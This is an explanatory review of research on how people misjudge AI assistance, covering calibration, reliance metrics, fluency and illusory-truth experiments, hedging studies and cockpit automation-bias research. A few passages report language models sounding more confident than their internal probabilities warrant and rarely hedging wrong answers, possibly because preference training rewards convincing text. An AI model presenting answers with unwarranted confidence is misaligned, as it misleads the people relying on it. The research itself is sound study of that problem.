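# Why people misjudge how much AI helps them: fluency, reduced effort and complacency

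## What does it mean to misjudge AI help, and how is it measured?

People who use AI for work or study form beliefs about whether its answers are right, how good their finished work is, and how long the work would have taken without it. Researchers in psychology and human–computer interaction compare these beliefs with measured results and often find that the two differ. Most recent studies concern large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, but the question is older. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) note in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that by 1997 automation researchers had already distinguished misuse of a machine (relying on it too much) from disuse (relying on it too little).

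### Three judgements, three yardsticks

People can misjudge how well they did with AI even when it helped them. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), a paper on self-assessment, cites an experiment that used the scale of the LSAT, the American law-school entrance test. People working with an LLM scored about 3 points above a comparison norm but overestimated their own scores by about 4 points. It therefore helps to distinguish three judgements: whether an AI output is correct, how well one performed with AI, and how much time or effort the AI saved.

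Researchers can use an answer key to test how well people judge whether an AI's answers are correct. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people an LLM's answers to exam and trivia questions, asked how probable it was that each answer was right, and checked the answers against a key. This works only for questions with one agreed answer. A long chatbot reply can have correct facts but faulty logic, and career advice has no answer key. For such cases, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring how much of the AI's text a person keeps, or checking, perhaps weeks later, whether the person reached their goal.

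Researchers need to score performance with a test or a grader, in the same units as the person's own estimate. They also have to decide whether to measure the person alone or the person working with AI. A score reached with AI reflects both the person's ability and the system's, so only a later test without AI shows what the person can do alone. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) describes students who practised with unrestricted access to an LLM, did worse in a later exam without it, and did not recognise that they had done worse.

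Time saved is the hardest of these to establish, because someone who has just finished a report with AI cannot observe how long the same report would have taken without it. They can only give a counterfactual estimate. Repeating the task without AI would not settle the question, because they would already be familiar with the problem. Researchers instead randomly assign people or tasks to an AI or no-AI condition, time the work in both, and use the difference in averages to estimate the time saved. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) did this with software developers in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, and collected the developers' forecasts before the random assignment.

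Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, give the error a formal definition. A speedup illusion exists when

(predicted time alone − predicted time with AI) > (actual time alone − actual time with AI).

Suppose people expect a task to take ten minutes alone and four with AI, but it actually takes ten and nine. The predicted saving is six minutes and the actual saving is one, and the whole error comes from the forecast of the AI-assisted time. In this design, one group predicts and another does the work, so that predicting does not make the task familiar to the people doing it. Researchers can therefore measure the illusion only on average and cannot tell which individuals hold it.

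Effort, unlike time, can't be measured with a clock. In a companion paper, *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) timed participants with a hidden clock and then had them fill in the NASA-TLX, a short questionnaire about how demanding, rushed and stressful the work felt. The measure of effort saved is therefore based on feelings that participants reported straight after the task.

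Even an accurate measure of time saved may not show how much value AI adds. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, surveyed 349 technical workers and asked separately about speed and the value of their work. The median answer was a threefold gain in speed but only 1.4 to 2 times the value. Speed can increase more than value when people use AI to quickly build things they would otherwise not have bothered to build, such as an interactive dashboard for data that hardly needed one. Experiments that use random assignment can also mislead if participants leave out certain tasks. In a February update on a second developer experiment, METR (2026) reported that 30% to 50% of the developers it surveyed were holding back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. Those missing tasks are probably the ones on which AI saves the most time.

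### Calibration and discrimination

A person's confidence in AI answers can go wrong in two independent ways. Suppose an AI model answers ten questions and gets seven right. Ana says she is 90% sure that each answer is correct. Ben says 90% for the seven right answers and 10% for the three wrong ones.

Calibration is how closely a person's confidence matches how often they, or the AI, are right. Ana is badly calibrated because she is 90% confident in answers that are right 70% of the time. Discrimination is how well a person can tell correct answers from incorrect ones, regardless of their average confidence. Ben does this perfectly, while Ana doesn't do it at all because she gives every answer the same rating.

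Steyvers and colleagues use standard measures of calibration and discrimination. To calculate expected calibration error, they sort the ratings into groups of similar confidence, find the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of right answers, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. Ana's ratings form one group, with an error of 20 points. Ben's form two, because he gave 90% to answers that were all right and 10% to answers that were all wrong, so his error is 10 points. The measure of discrimination is the area under the curve (AUC). It is calculated by pairing every right answer with every wrong one and finding the share of pairs in which the right answer received the higher rating. Ben rated the right answer higher in all 21 pairs, so he scores 1. Ana gave both answers the same rating in every pair, so she scores 0.5 if a tie counts as half, which is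 the score expected from guessing.

Now suppose someone warns Ana that the AI makes mistakes, and she lowers every rating to 70%. Her calibration becomes perfect, but she is still no better at picking out the three answers that need checking. Conversely, someone who rated the right answers 60% and the wrong ones 50% would separate them perfectly but have a calibration error of 43 points.

The distinction also applies to people's judgements of their own work. The review *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) reports that AI tools can reduce people's overconfidence while sometimes making their assessment of their own performance less precise. A study that reported only average overconfidence would show the improvement but not the loss of precision.

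### Following and rejecting

Confidence is a belief, whereas reliance is something a person does. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, give the example of a customer who distrusts a bank adviser and still decides that taking the advice is the best option. Trust questionnaires would miss that. Studies of reliance therefore record actions, and at their simplest they sort them into four cells:

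| | Person follows the AI | Person rejects the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI is right | Correct following | Underreliance, if the AI's answer was better than the person's own |
| AI is wrong | Overreliance, if the person's own judgement or a check would have done better | Correct rejection |

Overreliance means following wrong AI output when one's own judgement or a check would have done better. Underreliance means rejecting or discounting AI output that is better than one's own judgement. Both definitions depend on what the person would have done without AI, which we can't tell from the final answer alone. For example, someone who agrees with a wrong AI answer may have believed the same thing before seeing it.

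For this reason, Schemmer and colleagues ask people for a first answer, show them the advice, and then ask for a final answer. They count only the cases where the first answer and the advice differ. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) uses two ratios based on this design. One is the share of cases in which people switched to the AI's answer when they started wrong and the AI was right. The other is the share in which people kept their first answer when they started right and the AI was wrong. For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight of advice, which is the change from the first estimate to the final one divided by the difference between the first estimate and the advice. A person who guesses 100, sees advice of 200 and settles on 150 has a weight of advice of 0.5.

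Most of this evidence comes from a fairly artificial setting. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, of which 20 used a multi-step procedure of this kind and 20 tested lay people rather than specialists. Chatbot users, by contrast, often ask first and think afterwards, and over a long exchange their ideas and the model's become hard to separate.

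A high rate of following AI advice does not by itself show either error. The person may have already held the same opinion, or may be right to follow a good tool. Suppose a person and an AI model disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions. The AI is right on 70 and the person on the other 30, but nothing in the questions indicates who is right. The best policy is to follow the AI every time, which yields 70 right answers. If the person instead follows it on 70 questions picked at random, on average she accepts 49 right answers and 21 wrong ones, rejects 21 right ones and 9 wrong ones, and so gets 58 questions right. An observer who counted these outcomes would find 21 cases of overreliance and might recommend more scepticism, even though she would have scored higher by following the AI more often.

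Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) raise this objection in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They compare the person with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information, and split the shortfall into a loss from following the AI at the wrong rate and a loss from following it in the wrong cases. In the example, all twelve lost answers come from the rate. The split matters in practice because better information about individual answers would help a person who follows the AI in the wrong cases, but the person in the example had no such information.

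*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) proposes judging reliance by whether the AI could be expected to do better than the person, not by how a single case turned out. Suppose a person is right 60% of the time and an AI is right 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure and follows the AI in the rare case where it fails, the outcome is bad but the decision was still good. That seems right as a standard for the person's reasoning. It is still useful to count how often people follow wrong answers, because a patient or client bears the outcome however good the decision was.

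### When doing less is sensible

Cognitive offloading means handing part of a mental task to an outside aid such as a notebook, a calculator or an AI model. Yu and colleagues treat it as a trade-off in which delegating is worthwhile when doing the work oneself takes more effort than using the aid. The same reasoning applies to checking the aid's work. Suppose a check takes two minutes and always catches an error, and an error that slips through takes an hour to repair. If one AI answer in a hundred is wrong, a check saves an average of 0.6 minutes of repair, which is less than the two minutes it takes. If one in ten is wrong, it saves six minutes and is worth making. The break-even point is one error in thirty answers.

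People misjudge AI help when they hold a false belief about it, such as thinking the error rate is one in a hundred when it is one in ten, or when they make a choice that serves their own goals poorly, such as skipping a check despite knowing the error rate and caring about the time at stake. Evidence that people check less does not by itself show either kind of misjudgement. Guo and colleagues make a similar distinction between the two because the remedies differ. Publishing the AI's accuracy may correct a false belief, while a person who already knows the accuracy may need a stronger incentive or a prompt to think.

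Defining misjudgment by a person's "own goals" limits what counts. A recruiter who skims applications because the screening tool ranks them well may be putting in as much effort as they want to, even if the employer loses good candidates. Someone who uses a chatbot to make a dull task easier, knowing that it saves no time, is not mistaken either.

Whether people make these trade-offs well depends on metacognition, a person's monitoring of their own knowledge, performance and effort. *Designing Against Deskilling* describes the decision to hand work over as dependent on this monitoring, because people who think they understand the material will see little reason to work through it themselves. According to Yu and colleagues, people get some signal from their own minds about how hard a task is and how it is going, but no comparable signal from inside an LLM. If so, people should make more errors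 in judging the AI than in judging themselves.

### Candidate causes

Researchers have proposed several mechanisms that affect different judgements. Two of them, processing fluency and anchoring, affect how an output looks to the reader. Processing fluency is how easy information feels to take in. People use that ease as a cue to whether the information is true, but LLMs write smoothly even when they are wrong. Anchoring occurs when the first value or draft someone sees influences their later judgement more than it should as evidence.

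Other proposals concern the work people leave undone. In automation bias, a person uses an automated cue instead of searching for information themselves, and so follows the cue's errors or misses what it omits. Complacency is checking an automated system less than its error rate and the stakes warrant. In the arithmetic above, it begins where a person would lose more by skipping a check than by making it. In effort substitution, a person puts in less effort as the tool contributes more, which may be rational.

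People may overestimate how much time AI saves them because a task that felt easy seems to have been quick. They may also misjudge their own performance, because a beginner with AI can hand in work that looks like an expert's and take it as a sign of their own skill. People can also undervalue help. Ibrahim and colleagues list overestimating one's own abilities and distrust after past errors among the reasons people turn down good advice.

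These mechanisms are hard to tell apart by observation alone. A user who accepts a well-written wrong answer may have found the prose persuasive, come to trust the AI after a long run of good answers, or had no time to check. The causes also tend to occur together in everyday use, since more fluent models are often more accurate, and people who use AI heavily differ from those who avoid it. Researchers can separate the causes by randomly assigning users to conditions that differ in only one of them.

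In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge used-car prices with advice from an AI that drew on photographs and technical specifications. The researchers fixed the AI's accuracy at 75% whether or not its two assessments agreed. Showing people that the assessments agreed made them follow the advice more, whether it was right or wrong, so the display itself must have influenced them. It is harder to say whether they were foolish to follow it, because agreement between two sources is often a sign of truth outside the laboratory, and the participants had no way of knowing that here it didn't make the advice more likely to be right.

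## Why does fluent, confident text seem more accurate than it is?

Clear writing is another cue that often goes with truth but can mislead. Psychologists studied this cue long before chatbots existed, mostly using short trivia statements that people couldn't confirm or refute from memory.

### How ease becomes a sign of truth

The usual explanation is that when some feature of a statement makes it quick to take in, readers notice the ease but not where it came from. Without better evidence, they treat that feeling as information about the claim, and judge it more likely to be true than if it had been hard to read. Schwarz (2020) separates perceptual fluency, which depends on things like how long words stay on a screen, from ease in working out what the words mean. An LLM's answer usually appears in the same typeface as everything else on the page, so if it feels easier to read than other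 text, the ease probably comes from familiar phrasing and clear structure.

Much of the evidence comes from experiments that repeat statements, because people process a statement more easily the second time. *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth* (Reber and Unkelbach, 2010) describes the classic experiment, which Hasher and colleagues published in 1977. Participants heard forty statements, such as "Lithium is the lightest of all metals", and rated each from 1 (definitely false) to 7 (definitely true). In a later session they heard twenty of the statements again, mixed with twenty new ones, and gave the repeated statements higher ratings. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) collected 366 measurements of it from 182 studies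 with 31,184 participants.

Repetition could also raise belief through ordinary reasoning, since someone who remembers hearing a claim before may count that as support. Begg and colleagues tested this in 1992. Participants heard statements from a man and a woman, and the researchers told them that everything one of the two said was false. Participants later judged that speaker's statements true more often than new ones. Anyone who remembered the source would have rejected those statements, so the ease of processing a familiar statement explains the result better than memory does.

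In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) tested the effect of ease of reading without using repetition. They showed 229 students 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" on a white screen, some in easily visible blue or red and others in green, yellow or light blue. Students judged the less visible statements true about as often as chance, and the highly visible ones more often. A statement's colour has no bearing on whether it is true, so ease of reading is the most likely explanation. The effect was small, at about 0.13 standard deviations, compared with an average of about half a standard deviation in repetition studies. Rhyme seems to work in the same way. Reber and Unkelbach cite an experiment in which people found "Birds of a feather flock together" more believable than "Birds of a feather flock conjointly".

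According to *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, people learn from experience to associate ease with truth. If so, they should also be able to learn the reverse, which Unkelbach tested in 2007 by training people on statements they knew to be true or false. When all the easy-to-read statements in training were false, participants later judged hard-to-read statements as more likely to be true. The training used colour contrast to make statements easy or hard to read, but its effect also carried over to repeated statements. Chatbot users could presumably learn to distrust smooth prose too, but they would need to find out which answers were wrong, and often they never do.

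### When ease is a good guide

Reber and Unkelbach use Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, to ask whether people *should* treat fluency as a sign of truth:

P(true | fluent) = P(fluent | true) × P(true) ÷ [P(fluent | true) × P(true) + P(fluent | false) × P(false)]

If hearing a statement again makes it more fluent by the same amount whether it is true or false, then P(fluent | true) and P(fluent | false) are equal and cancel out, so P(true | fluent) equals P(true). A familiar statement is then as likely to be true as the average statement the person has come across. If people come across more true statements than false ones, believing what feels familiar will be right more than half the time.

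As an example, they suppose that 90% of familiar statements are true and that a person judges 60% of them true, without knowing which are which. The person is right in 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58% of cases. The 60% is realistic, because 71 students in one experiment judged 58.7% of repeated statements true. But someone who accepted every familiar statement would be right 90% of the time, so the person in the example relies too little on fluency.

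This supports a general willingness to believe, but it does not help anyone find the errors. Fluency can help people tell true statements from false ones only if the true ones are more fluent.

Among human writers, fluent text is plausibly more likely to be accurate, since people who understand a subject tend to explain it more clearly. Suppose half the answers on a web forum are right, and that 80% of the right answers are well written but only 40% of the wrong ones. A well-written answer then has a two-in-three chance of being right. If everyone starts running their answers through an LLM that makes them all well written without making any more of them right, that chance falls to one in two. A reader who still assumes it is two in three will overestimate it by 17 percentage points.

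Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "Made with AI"*, describe the same change in terms of costly signals. A signal is trustworthy when it is hard to fake, and good prose was hard to fake because it required education and editing. With generative AI it takes almost no effort, so experts and people who are making things up can now produce equally polished text.

It can still be sensible to believe fluent AI text if the model is usually right. People misjudge the text when its fluency makes them expect the model to be more accurate than it is, or overlook a clue that would have exposed an error.

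### Which fluency effects failed to replicate

The colour experiments have not replicated well. Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, ran two online studies with statements in high or low contrast. People read the high-contrast statements faster, so the contrast did make reading easier, but they did not judge them more likely to be true. A 2008 experiment had found that a sudden switch from hard to easy text raised belief, but the new studies did not find this effect. When Aktepe and Heck pooled their results with the published studies, the effect of contrast looked less robust than psychologists had thought.

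Repetition has much more evidence behind it, though that research has problems too. In the *Peer Review File* (2026) for Ye and colleagues' analysis, a statistician warned that the first draft probably overstated the effect, because small studies tended to report larger effects and the draft did not correct for this, as the published version does. Another reviewer pointed out that the weak effect of colour contrast does not show that ease of seeing matters less than ease of understanding. Changing a sentence's colour may increase the feeling of ease less than repeating the sentence does, so a fair comparison would first have to match the size of those increases.

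The evidence is clearer against a related claim, that hard-to-read text makes people stop and think. In a well-known experiment with 40 participants, people solved more trick maths problems when the problems appeared in a hard-to-read font. *Disfluent fonts don't help people solve math problems* (Meyer and Frederick, 2015) pooled that experiment with 16 attempts to replicate it and found no effect on how many problems people solved. The pooled sample was over 7,000, according to the Learning Scientists' *The Elusive Effect of Font Disfluency on Problem Solving* (2016). The fonts slowed people down slightly but did not help people of higher or lower ability, or in any setting the researchers examined. *Disfluent Difficulties Are Not Desirable Difficulties* (Taylor, Sanson and colleagues) likewise found that Sans Forgetica, a deliberately awkward typeface, did not help people remember what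 they read.

Designers therefore have little reason to think that making AI answers harder to read would make users check them. The theory's application to AI text rests mainly on the repetition studies, but a chatbot's answer is usually new to the reader. The answer may be fluent because its phrasing is familiar, though that is an extrapolation from the original experiments.

### What readers think a language model knows

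Steyvers and colleagues compared two measures of confidence in the same real LLM answers. The first was the model's internal confidence, calculated from the probabilities it assigned to the possible answers. The second was how likely a person thought the answer was to be correct after reading the model's explanation, without seeing the internal figure. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered exam-style multiple-choice questions from a large collection, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions in a few words.

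Participants in the two main experiments each judged 40 answers. In the first, 122 people read the models' ordinary explanations. In the second, 179 people read explanations that varied in length and in how much confidence they expressed. The table gives the calibration error (lower is better) followed by the AUC (higher is better). The last column comes from an analysis of the second experiment that matched the wording of the explanations to the model's internal confidence.

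| Model | Model's internal confidence | People reading ordinary explanations | People reading matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.104 / 0.751 | 0.264 / 0.589 | 0.150 / 0.694 |
| PaLM2 | 0.154 / 0.746 | 0.291 / 0.602 | 0.225 / 0.652 |
| GPT-4o | 0.141 / 0.781 | 0.165 / 0.593 | 0.111 / 0.689 |

People who read the models' ordinary explanations were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models' internal probabilities separated the two much better, so the explanations left out useful information. On the multiple-choice questions, people's errors were mostly overestimates of the models' accuracy.

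Some of that overconfidence may come from the choice of questions. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models' confidence was low. GPT-4o got 85% right in a sample of 5,000 trivia questions but only 63% of those in the experiment. A participant who expected 85% would have looked overconfident despite judging the model's usual accuracy correctly. But the choice of questions can't be the whole explanation, because PaLM2 did about equally well on the full sample (51%) and the experiment's questions (50%), and its readers had the largest calibration error.

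The low AUC is harder to interpret as a mistake. Most participants knew little about the subjects, and those who rated their knowledge of a topic above 50% were not detectably better at judging the answers. Participants may have had nothing better than the text to rely on.

In the second experiment, the longest explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. A third version had about nine words and gave only the answer and the model's confidence in it. People's confidence rose with each increase in length, but they got no better at spotting errors. The AUC was 0.54 for the longest explanations and 0.57 for the nine-word version.

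Steyvers and colleagues conclude that readers processed the explanations shallowly and used length as a shortcut. A likely reason is that people who can explain something in detail usually know more about it than people who can't. Fluency doesn't account for the effect, since a hundred words are no easier to read than nine.

### Sounding sure

Expressed confidence is also different from fluency. "I am not sure that the answer is A" is about as easy to read as "I am sure that the answer is A". Readers do pay attention to doubt when a model expresses it. When Steyvers and colleagues varied this wording separately from length, people's confidence dropped clearly from "sure" to "somewhat sure" and again to "not sure".

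The researchers kept only the judgements in which the model's wording happened to match its internal confidence, to see what would happen if the wording always did. For GPT-3.5, a match meant "not sure" when internal confidence was 65% or lower, "somewhat sure" up to 75%, and "sure" above that. Calibration and discrimination improved for all three models (last column of the table).

The reported gain is somewhat inflated, because the researchers picked the cut-offs that gave the best results on the same data. But averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, the calibration error was 0.203 and the AUC 0.649, still better than with ordinary explanations. A further experiment with 81 people and less formulaic hedges produced similar results. In all of these experiments, the researchers did the matching afterwards, in the analysis, so no participant used a system whose hedges they could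 learn to rely on.

Matched wording helped participants judge the model's answers, but it did not raise their own scores on the multiple-choice questions, because knowing that an answer is doubtful does not tell you which one is right. Participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful would be more useful to someone who could look up the right one.

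The wording of a hedge may also matter. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, gave 404 people medical questions along with answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the answers expressed doubt in the first person, people agreed with the AI less often and got more questions right. Impersonal doubt, such as "It's not clear, but...", had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

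Hedges can help only if models use them when their answers are likely to be wrong. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou et al., 2024) found that the chatbots of the time rarely expressed uncertainty, even in wrong answers. When the researchers asked the models to state their confidence, an average of 47% of the confident answers were wrong. Models have become far more accurate since then, so this figure should not be used as an estimate for current systems. The study also found that people relied heavily on plain statements with no marker of certainty, which suggests that readers take the absence of a hedge as a sign of confidence.

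Steyvers and colleagues offer two possible reasons why models sound more confident than their internal probabilities justify. Developers train models on human preferences, and people prefer long, detailed explanations, so training may reward text that is too convincing. Alternatively, once a model has given an answer, it may produce whatever text best fits that answer. The experiment's instructions probably contributed too, because the researchers told the model which answer it had given and asked it to explain that answer, but did not ask how confident it was.

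### Wrong answers that read well

An early field experiment showed that AI could make work look better while making it wrong more often. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2023) tested 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some with GPT-4 and some without. The researchers chose one task, a business case, because it was beyond the model's ability. Consultants had to combine a spreadsheet with interview notes to reach the right recommendation. About 84% of those without AI got it right, compared with 60% to 70% of those with it. Yet graders rated the AI users' written recommendations more highly, even when comparing only consultants whose answers were wrong.

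Current models would probably solve that case, so the result can't be used to estimate how often consultants would go wrong today. It does show that writing can get better while answers get less accurate, but not that fluency misled the consultants. They may have accepted GPT-4's answer because it had done well on other work, or because they found its reasons hard to fault.

More recent papers often blame fluency without testing its effect. Zhang and colleagues asked 81 people to rate true and fabricated summaries. With no other information, people gave the fabricated ones an average of 6.28 and the true ones 5.78, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers call this a "fluency trap", but they included no clumsy summaries for comparison. Readers who knew nothing about the topics would have produced the same result.

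Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Eroding the Truth-Default*, use the same phrase for their finding that people rated GPT-4's news fragments as more human-like than those of six other models. They did not measure the fragments' fluency. Seeming human is also different from being believed, and on average their participants found AI-written and human-written fragments about equally credible. Chen, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Between Knowledge and Care*, describe a "fluency illusion" after seven doctors scored and discussed AI answers about diabetes. Doctors are well placed to notice polished answers with weak medical content, but their ratings can't show whether the polish would have misled a patient.

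### Do labels outweigh fluency?

How believable fluent text seems depends partly on who readers think wrote it, and telling them that an AI did often lowers their opinion of it. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments by Altay and Gilardi in which the label "AI-generated" made people think news headlines were less accurate, even when the headlines were true or a human had written them. *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026) reviews similar findings, including a study in which identical texts got much better ratings when labelled "Human" than when labelled "AI". But in another study it reviews, an AI label didn't change trust in the text, though it made the text's creator seem less qualified.

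These results are evidence against the strong claim that fluent prose overrides everything else. Readers also consider what they know about the source, and sometimes little else. In the first experiment of *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings*, people judged whether a statement was true by whether it came from an expert or a layperson. Adding a picture, which researchers expect to make a statement easier to process, had no effect.

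An AI label and a feeling of ease can both affect how someone judges a text, so a person might trust AI text less in general and still find a smooth AI answer more convincing than a clumsy one. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence of a similar split, in which warnings about AI errors lowered people's trust in the system but did not stop them from relying on particular misleading articles.

A label that makes people doubt true and false statements equally doesn't help them tell the two apart. If the AI text is mostly accurate, such a label will mainly make people rely on it too little. Readers in Zhang and colleagues' study were much better at telling true summaries from fabricated ones when they saw a display of how much of each summary had verified support. They rated the true summaries 4.15 points higher. The display was always correct because the researchers had set it by hand. An automatic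 version of the score was barely better than chance at detecting false answers across 200 test questions (AUC 0.535).

### What an experiment would have to hold constant

Akpinar and colleagues came fairly close to isolating the effect of polish. They gave 69 readers with a background in machine learning three versions of research abstracts: the original, one edited by an LLM, and one that an LLM wrote from the full paper. Readers could not reliably tell which was which. They rated the edited abstracts highest for clarity and trustworthiness, and the fully generated ones lowest.

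Smoother language may well explain the higher trust in the edited abstracts, since they report the same research as the originals. But the researchers also told the LLM to keep to 150 to 200 words, use short sentences and state the main results, so the edited versions may have been better summaries. If so, readers were right to prefer them. The low ratings for the fully generated abstracts are also hard to reconcile with the idea that readers trust any text an LLM has polished.

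To isolate fluency, researchers would need two versions of each answer with the same claims, reasons and level of confidence, and about the same number of words. The versions should differ only in how easy they are to read, for example because one uses rarer words or more tangled sentences. Readers would also need to believe that both came from the same source. Loth and colleagues call for similar experiments, which change features of the text while keeping its content fixed.

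Changing one feature of a text without changing another is hard. When Steyvers and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write a short, unsure explanation of why the answer to a physics question was A, the explanation it produced ended with D as the correct answer. A reader who then lost confidence in A would have been responding to the contradiction as well as the unsure wording. Independent raters would therefore need to check that both versions of a text contain the same information, and reading times could confirm that one is easier to read, as they did for Aktepe and Heck.

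Even when smooth and clumsy versions of an AI's answers are compared, readers might believe the clumsy version less because they infer that its writer is careless or uneducated, not because it is harder to read. Telling every participant how often the AI is right would reduce this problem, since they would have less need to guess its competence from its style. The study should also include both correct and incorrect answers, and some readers who know enough to catch the errors. If smooth wording raised belief in right and wrong answers alike, it would have affected only readers' calibration, meaning how well their confidence matches the answers' accuracy. If knowledgeable readers caught fewer errors in the smooth version, fluency would have kept them from using what they already knew.

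## Why do people stop checking automation that usually works?

Fluent prose can mislead people who read an answer closely, but people also make mistakes because they stop looking closely when a tool has often been right. Psychologists first studied this problem in cockpits and control rooms, where computers took over tasks such as detecting faults and human operators monitored the computers.

### Omissions, commissions and complacency

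In *Automation*, a report for NASA on four years of research, Skitka distinguishes two errors that automation bias can cause. People make a commission error when they follow a wrong prompt without checking it or despite evidence against it. A lawyer who copies an invented precedent from a chatbot makes this error. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the automated aid did not report it. This happens when a lawyer relies on a chatbot's summary of a contract and never learns of a penalty clause that the summary left out.

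Complacency is about how much people check, whether or not errors result. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) quotes the definition used by NASA's incident-reporting system: self-satisfaction that may lead to a lack of vigilance, "based on an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". A pilot who stops looking at the gauges on an uneventful flight may be complacent without making any error. A pilot who reads a gauge, sees that it contradicts the computer and believes the computer anyway has checked, but shows automation bias.

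### Two experiments in a simulated cockpit

In 1993 Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published what they described as the first empirical evidence that complacency harms performance. A 1992 report describes an experiment of the same design, in which 24 adults did three tasks at once on a computer: keeping a target centred with a joystick, managing the fuel in an aircraft's tanks, and supervising an automated system that watched four meters for malfunctions. When the automation missed a malfunction, they had ten seconds to notice that a pointer had shifted and press a key. The researchers told them to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel, but also warned that the automation was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

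Sixteen malfunctions occurred in each ten-minute block. In the constant-reliability group, the automation detected 14 of the 16 for half of the people and 9 for the rest. In the variable-reliability group, it alternated between those two levels from one block to the next. The groups did not differ significantly in the first block, but in every later block the variable-reliability group caught more of the malfunctions the automation missed. After the fourth block, that group caught more than 80% of them, while the constant-reliability group's detection rate stayed low.

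Whether the constant automation caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions or only 9 made no detectable difference to how well people monitored it. This does not fit the simple idea that people stop checking a machine because it is usually right, since one that misses 7 malfunctions in 16 is often wrong. Parasuraman and colleagues suggest that people who use an unchanging system form a view of it early on and stop revising it. But each half of the group had so few people that the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of reliability.

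*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who had an automated aid with people who had none. Skitka's NASA report describes what appears to be the same experiment in detail. Eighty students flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes each, steering with a joystick while responding to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half of them had an aid that announced events and recommended a response. It failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions six times. The researchers told these students that the aid could make both kinds of mistake, but that their gauges and map were always right.

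| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 events on which the aid was right | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Events missed, of the 6 that the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 | none given |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

On average, students with the aid missed 41% of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 3%. Students with the aid also followed about two-thirds of its wrong instructions, although they could have caught every one by checking the gauges or the map.

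The abstract of the 1999 article emphasises that students without the aid outperformed those with it. This was true on the twelve events where the aid failed, but students with the aid scored five points higher overall. They gave about eleven more correct responses on the 88 ordinary events and about six fewer on the other twelve. Part of that shortfall comes from the design, because students without an aid had no wrong instructions to follow. The researchers also counted any response as a success on the six unannounced events, but only correct responses on the 88 ordinary ones.

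### A matter of attention

On average, the students underrated their aid. They thought it announced 81% of events and gave correct instructions 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94% for both. Overestimating its reliability therefore can't explain why they missed so much. They also didn't put the attention they saved into steering, which was no better than in the group without the aid. They found the task just as difficult as that group did and reported just as much effort.

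Students who felt that the aid let them hand over responsibility followed more of its wrong instructions (correlation 0.66). According to the report's table, students who thought the aid was often wrong followed fewer (−0.44), but the report's text describes the opposite. If the table is right, suspicious students may have checked more, or students who checked more may have found more mistakes.

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, traces complacency and automation bias to overlapping processes in which attention is central. An operator with several tasks attends to the manual ones while the automated one seems to be under control. The operator checks the automated task's gauges less often and so misses its failures. When the automation issues a prompt, the operator may read that instead of the gauge. The operator may also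 look at the right gauge without taking in what it shows.

The 1993 experiment supports this account. When people only had to monitor the automation, they detected its failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability was constant. They became complacent only when they had other tasks to do at the same time. Someone who reads one AI answer with nothing else to do may therefore check it far better than someone who supervises several AI agents between meetings.

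Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that both experts and novices become complacent, and that simple practice does not eliminate complacency. They also concluded that automation bias affects both individuals and teams, and that training and instructions do not prevent it.

The results of Skitka's second experiment were consistent with most of this. It tested 144 students, a third of them alone and the rest in pairs, on a shorter version of the flight task. Having a partner made no detectable difference to either kind of error, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to every instruction from the aid. Telling students that they must verify the instructions did not reliably help either. But students whose training explained omission and commission errors followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. They still missed just as many unannounced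 events as the others, perhaps because there was no instruction to prompt them to check.

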